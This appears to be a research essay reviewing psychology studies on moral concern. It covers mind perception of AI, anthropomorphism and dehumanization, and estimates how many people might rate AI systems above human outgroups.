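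The neighbor question is a rough measure, since a person may not want a heavy drinker next door for practical reasons. The single statement about ruling over nature covers only part of how people regard animals. But Jaeger found a similar pattern with quite different questions among 1,566 people in the Netherlands. Those more prejudiced against immigrants also viewed eating meat more favorably, felt less guilty about it and ate more of it.

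Jaeger reviews social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups ranking above others, as one explanation for the link between ethnic prejudice and disregard for animals. Someone who likes hierarchy may place both immigrants and animals near the bottom. In studies by Dhont and others, the link was no longer significant after they adjusted for this preference. Jackson (2019) also found that the preference was associated with both attitudes, but a link between them remained after the adjustment.

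All of this is consistent with a large minority ranking nature above outgroups, because a correlation doesn't determine which of a person's two scores is higher. Suppose scores for nature and outgroups follow bell curves of equal width, and outgroups average half a standard deviation higher. If the two scores are uncorrelated, 36 percent of people will rate nature higher. The figure falls to 31 percent at a correlation of .5 and 21 percent at .8.

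In the multinational surveys, people who valued nature *over* humans tended to be slightly more biased against outgroups. This is harder to reconcile with Jaeger's results, which suggest that people who respect animals are less prejudiced.

Both can be true, because the tilt toward nature also depends on the outgroup score. For example, if prejudice correlates at −.2 with concern for nature and at −.4 with concern for outgroups, and the two kinds of concern vary equally and correlate at .5, then prejudice correlates at +.2 with the tilt. Prejudiced people would care less about nature than others do, but their concern for outgroups would be lower still, so they would tilt more toward nature. The link between tilt and bias also comes partly from how the tilt is measured, because giving outgroups a low score can make someone count as a tree-hugger.

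## How people might rank AI systems against humans

The 2021 paper compared animals and ecosystems with human outgroups. None of its hypotheses concerned machines, so any conclusion about AI is an extrapolation. In 2018 Crimston, one of the paper's authors, wrote an article for general readers about a review of the field by Crimston and colleagues. Crimston ended the article, *How we decide who and what we care about* (Medical Xpress), by asking whether robots should enter the moral circle.

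Crimston suggested that the answer could depend on whether people think robots feel pain, pleasure or fear, and on whether robots seem humanlike or entirely artificial. It could also depend on whether people are looking for reasons to include robots or exclude them, and on whether robots' needs conflict with human ones. According to the article, people are less likely to include groups they see as lacking basic human traits. The article makes no prediction about robots and does not compare them with outgroups.

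The extrapolation from nature to AI has four steps:

1. People differ in how much mind they attribute to AI.
2. People who see more mind in an AI system care more about it.
3. Some people attribute relatively little mind to some humans.
4. So some people may give an AI system more moral worth than a human outgroup.

The last statement could be false even if the first three are true. The people who see a mind in AI might not be the ones who see little mind in refugees. Even if they are, the difference might be too small to close the gap between a machine and a person.

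### Seeing a mind in AI

People disagree about how much mind AI has. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, asked participants to place AI on a slider from 0, an object with no intelligence, to 100, a mentally and emotionally mature human. In a group that had just read that AI is bad at understanding emotions, the average answer was 27 and the standard deviation was 26, so some people must have answered far above the average.

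Experiments can test whether seeing more mind in something leads to more concern for it. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which 2,702 American adults read about a fictional assistant called Corion. In one, 256 people read either that Corion felt intense pleasure when a cool breeze entered the room or that it felt nothing. Those who read about the pleasure rated Corion's mind about 45 points higher on a 100-point scale.

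Their moral concern rose much less. Agreement that fairness applies to robots and AIs rose by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Scores on questions about treating robots and AIs with respect and not damaging them rose by about a third of a point, just short of statistical significance. In the largest experiment, with 1,451 people, both kinds of concern rose significantly. Even then, whether Corion was described as sentient explained about half of the variation in perceived mind but only about 2 percent of the variation in concern.

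The link between mind and concern therefore exists for AI, but it was weak in these experiments. This may be partly because participants rated Corion's mind but reported their concern for robots and AIs in general. Someone could feel sorry for Corion without thinking differently about other robots and AIs.

Pauketat and colleagues also varied autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself. Some participants read that Corion had switched itself on and decided to read about wind instead of doing calculations. This raised ratings of its mind by about 28 points, ratings of its capacity to feel by about 30 points, and agreement with treating AIs well by about 0.6 points. The story described Corion's choices but not its feelings, so autonomy may increase concern partly because people assume that anything with its own goals also has feelings. Autonomy also made people see AI as more harmful in all three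 experiments that varied it.

An earlier survey of 300 Americans by Pauketat and Anthis (2022), in *Predicting the Moral Consideration of Artificial Intelligences*, looked for the kinds of people who care about AI. The strongest predictors of concern were:

- prejudice against AIs for being made of silicon rather than living matter, which they call substratism and had expected to go with less concern
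- identifying as a science fiction fan
- techno-animism, the belief that technology can have a spirit or life force
- positive emotions toward AIs

Pauketat and Anthis tested the general tendency to anthropomorphize and social dominance orientation, the preference for hierarchy, but neither was among the strongest predictors. They also counted mind perception as one dimension of moral consideration. The extrapolation has to separate the two because it treats mind perception as a reason for moral consideration.

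*Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) reports a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options that differ in several features at once, so that researchers can estimate the effect of each feature separately. In each of 13 rounds, 1,163 Americans read descriptions of two artificial beings and chose which would be more morally wrong to harm. The table shows how many percentage points some features added to the chance that participants would choose a being.

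| Feature | Compared with | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgments to a great extent | not at all | +23.7 |
| Expresses emotions to a great extent | not at all | +22.1 |
| Recognizes emotions to a great extent | not at all | +18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans to a great extent | not at all | +17.6 |
| Has a humanlike body | no body | +15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage to a great extent | not at all | +12.2 |
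| Acts autonomously to a great extent | not at all | +10.6 |

Trying to avoid damage is arguably the most direct sign on this list that something can suffer, yet it had only about half the effect of acting on moral judgments. Gray and colleagues classify telling right from wrong as part of agency, not experience. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people find AIs threatening and grant them moral consideration only if they show good intentions. If so, concern for an AI may depend more on whether it seems friendly than on whether it seems to have a mind.

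Participants had to pick one of the two beings even if they saw nothing wrong with harming either. The effects therefore show which AIs people favor over others, not how much they care about any of them.

### Humanlike AI and the humanity of people

The extrapolation is most plausible if people who see more mind in machines also see less in other people. *Blurring the Boundary between Consumers and Consumption Objects* reports this pattern across four studies, in which people more inclined to anthropomorphize were also more inclined to dehumanize others and to support dehumanizing policies. Using devices with humanlike features was associated with both tendencies. These are correlations, so they don't show whether humanlike technology changes how people see one another.

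Kim and McGill tested that in five experiments. They propose that an emotionally skilled AI starts to seem like part of the same category as humans. People still see less mind in the AI than in a person, so including it lowers their impression of the whole category, much as thinking about one corrupt politician lowers trust in politicians generally.

In one experiment, 651 people each read about a virtual therapist that responds to subtle emotions, a program that makes medical diagnoses, or a program that summarizes survey answers. They then rated how much people in general lack human qualities, for example by being cold and mechanical. The average rating was 3.12 out of 7 after reading about the therapist, 2.92 after the diagnosis program and 2.86 after the survey program. Participants saw the diagnosis program as more capable of thought than the survey program, but reading about it did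 not significantly change how they saw other humans.

The direction of the effect also depended on how alien the machine seemed. In another experiment, 451 people watched a robot either dance or do parkour. Those who saw it dance rated people as less human than those who saw it do parkour (3.32 against 2.99 on the dehumanization scale). When participants also read that the robot had X-ray and thermal vision, the result reversed (2.83 against 3.16). Kim and McGill suggest that an extreme machine no longer seems to belong with humans, so people look more human by contrast. An AI system with abilities far beyond any person's might therefore have the opposite effect from a friendly chatbot.

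Kim and McGill also studied a choice with real stakes, offering 331 people a 25-cent bonus that they could donate to a mental health fund for customer service staff. Of those who had read about a virtual assistant that adapts to customers' emotional needs, 37 percent donated, compared with 50 percent of those who had read about an assistant that writes summaries. However, the summaries were meant to save customers from repeating themselves to a human operator, so that description may simply have reminded readers that the operators exist.

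A supplementary experiment in the paper's *Methodological Details Appendix* avoids this problem. 844 people read about a furniture website and said how much of a possible 5,000-point prize, worth about $50, they would give to a housing charity. Participants pledged an average of 1,318 points when the site had an AI designer with a mascot and a conversational style, and 1,716 when the AI had neither. On a site without AI, adding a mascot and first-person language made no significant difference.

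These effects are mostly small, and they concern people in general or employees, not stigmatized groups. If a humanlike chatbot makes everyone seem slightly less human, the effect might be the same for neighbors and refugees. Even then, outgroups could be closer to being ranked below an AI. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, a 2026 review, notes that people often consider those experiencing homelessness the most unlike themselves, which makes it harder to imagine their inner lives. It also describes brain imaging research in which thinking about such groups was less likely to activate regions associated with social cognition.

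### What averages leave open

The four online surveys behind *Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion* covered AI by asking participants to rate technological targets, such as supercomputers, alongside people and nature. According to Dolan, both liberals and conservatives placed family and friends far above AI, and conservatives showed slightly more concern for AI than liberals did. The unsurprising finding that AI ranks below family doesn't show whether anyone ranks AI above outgroups.

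Even a large gap between the average ratings of AI and outgroups would not rule this out. In each of the two imaginary populations below, 100 people rate both from 0 to 3, and the averages are 0.2 for AI and 1.9 for outgroups.

| Population | Number of people | AI | Outgroups |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| A | 90 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 70 | 0 | 2 |

A tenth of people in population A put AI first, and nobody in population B does. With these averages and whole-number ratings, the share could be anywhere from 0 to 20 percent. It can't be higher because the ratings of AI total only 20 points, and each person who puts AI first must give it at least one point.

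Two of Kim and McGill's experiments are closer to what is needed because the same participants placed both AI and a human on the slider from object to mature human. The human was a random stranger in one experiment and a customer service operator in the other. The last column estimates how many participants rated the AI as more human than the person, assuming that the differences between each participant's two ratings follow a bell curve.

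| Human rated, and AI's emotional skill | AI | Human | Average gap | Standard deviation of gap | Estimated share rating AI higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger, low skill | 26.6 | 83.4 | 56.8 | 34.0 | 5% |
| Stranger, high skill | 40.9 | 77.8 | 36.9 | 40.5 | 18% |
| Operator, low skill | 28.1 | 88.3 | 60.2 | 33.5 | 4% |
| Operator, high skill | 38.6 | 83.7 | 45.1 | 41.2 | 14% |

These shares are rough, since a slider that stops at 0 and 100 can't produce a true bell curve. They also concern humanness, not moral worth. Still, they show how a sizable minority could reverse the order despite a 37-point gap between the averages.

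The same figures also reveal whether people who rated AI as more human rated humans as less so. If H is a person's rating of the human and A their rating of the AI, then:

Var(H − A) = Var(H) + Var(A) − 2Cov(H, A)

Kim and McGill report the spread of both ratings and of the gap between them, which is enough to calculate the correlation between the two ratings. It is negative in all four groups, at −.17, −.18, −.07 and −.39 in the order of the table. The extrapolation requires a negative correlation, but careless answers would also produce one, because the slider always started at 50. Anyone who left both ratings near the middle would have rated the AI higher in humanness than the average participant did, and the human lower, without holding any view about either.

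### How AI differs from animals and forests

People readily believe that animals feel pain, but they mostly credit AI with the ability to think and act. In every study for which Kim and McGill's appendix reports separate scores, participants rated AI higher for agency (thinking and acting) than for experience (feeling). Even those who had read that AI's emotional abilities were astonishing gave it 4.5 out of 7 for agency and only 2.7 for experience. Since people tend to base rights on experience and responsibility on agency, someone who sees a powerful mind in an AI system might blame it more when things go wrong, without wanting to protect it.

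People also fear AI in a way they do not fear forests or cows. Pauketat and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 48 percent of American adults agreed that AI was a likely cause of human extinction, and research in which people perceived AI systems as an outgroup. If those people ranked AI against refugees, they would be comparing two outgroups, and dislike could lower their ranking of either one.

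People could be less concerned about AI systems because companies make and sell them. In the conjoint experiment, participants were 9.9 percentage points less likely to choose a being that worked for a business than one that provided companionship. But they were also less likely to choose one that provided entertainment (by 11.5 points) or was the subject of scientific experiments (by 8.2 points), so they may have been favoring companions rather than penalizing commerce. Companies can also give an AI system a warmer voice or a more expressive face, so an update might change how a person ranks it.

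People who care most about nature don't necessarily care most about AI. Liberals tend to show more concern than conservatives for animals and plants but, in the online samples, slightly less for AI. If that small difference holds up, tree-huggers may not be the people most likely to rank AI above human outgroups.

### A direct test

To test this directly, researchers could ask the same people to rate several AI systems and several human outgroups, with no limit on how much concern they can give, and count how many rate AI higher. People in the online samples already rated both supercomputers and outgroups, so researchers could make a first count from existing data. But a supercomputer is a poor stand-in for a chatbot that someone talks to every day, so a new study should include AI companions and assistants that people use.

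Researchers should leave murderers off the list of outgroups and count ties separately. Repeating the ratings a few weeks later would help separate firm preferences from careless answers.

Participants would also rate the minds of the AI systems and the outgroup members, with separate questions about experience and agency. If the 2021 pattern extends to AI, participants who rank AI first should see more mind in AI and less in outgroups than other participants do. If they see as much mind in outgroup members as everyone else does, fondness for a particular AI system would explain their ranking better than dehumanization would.
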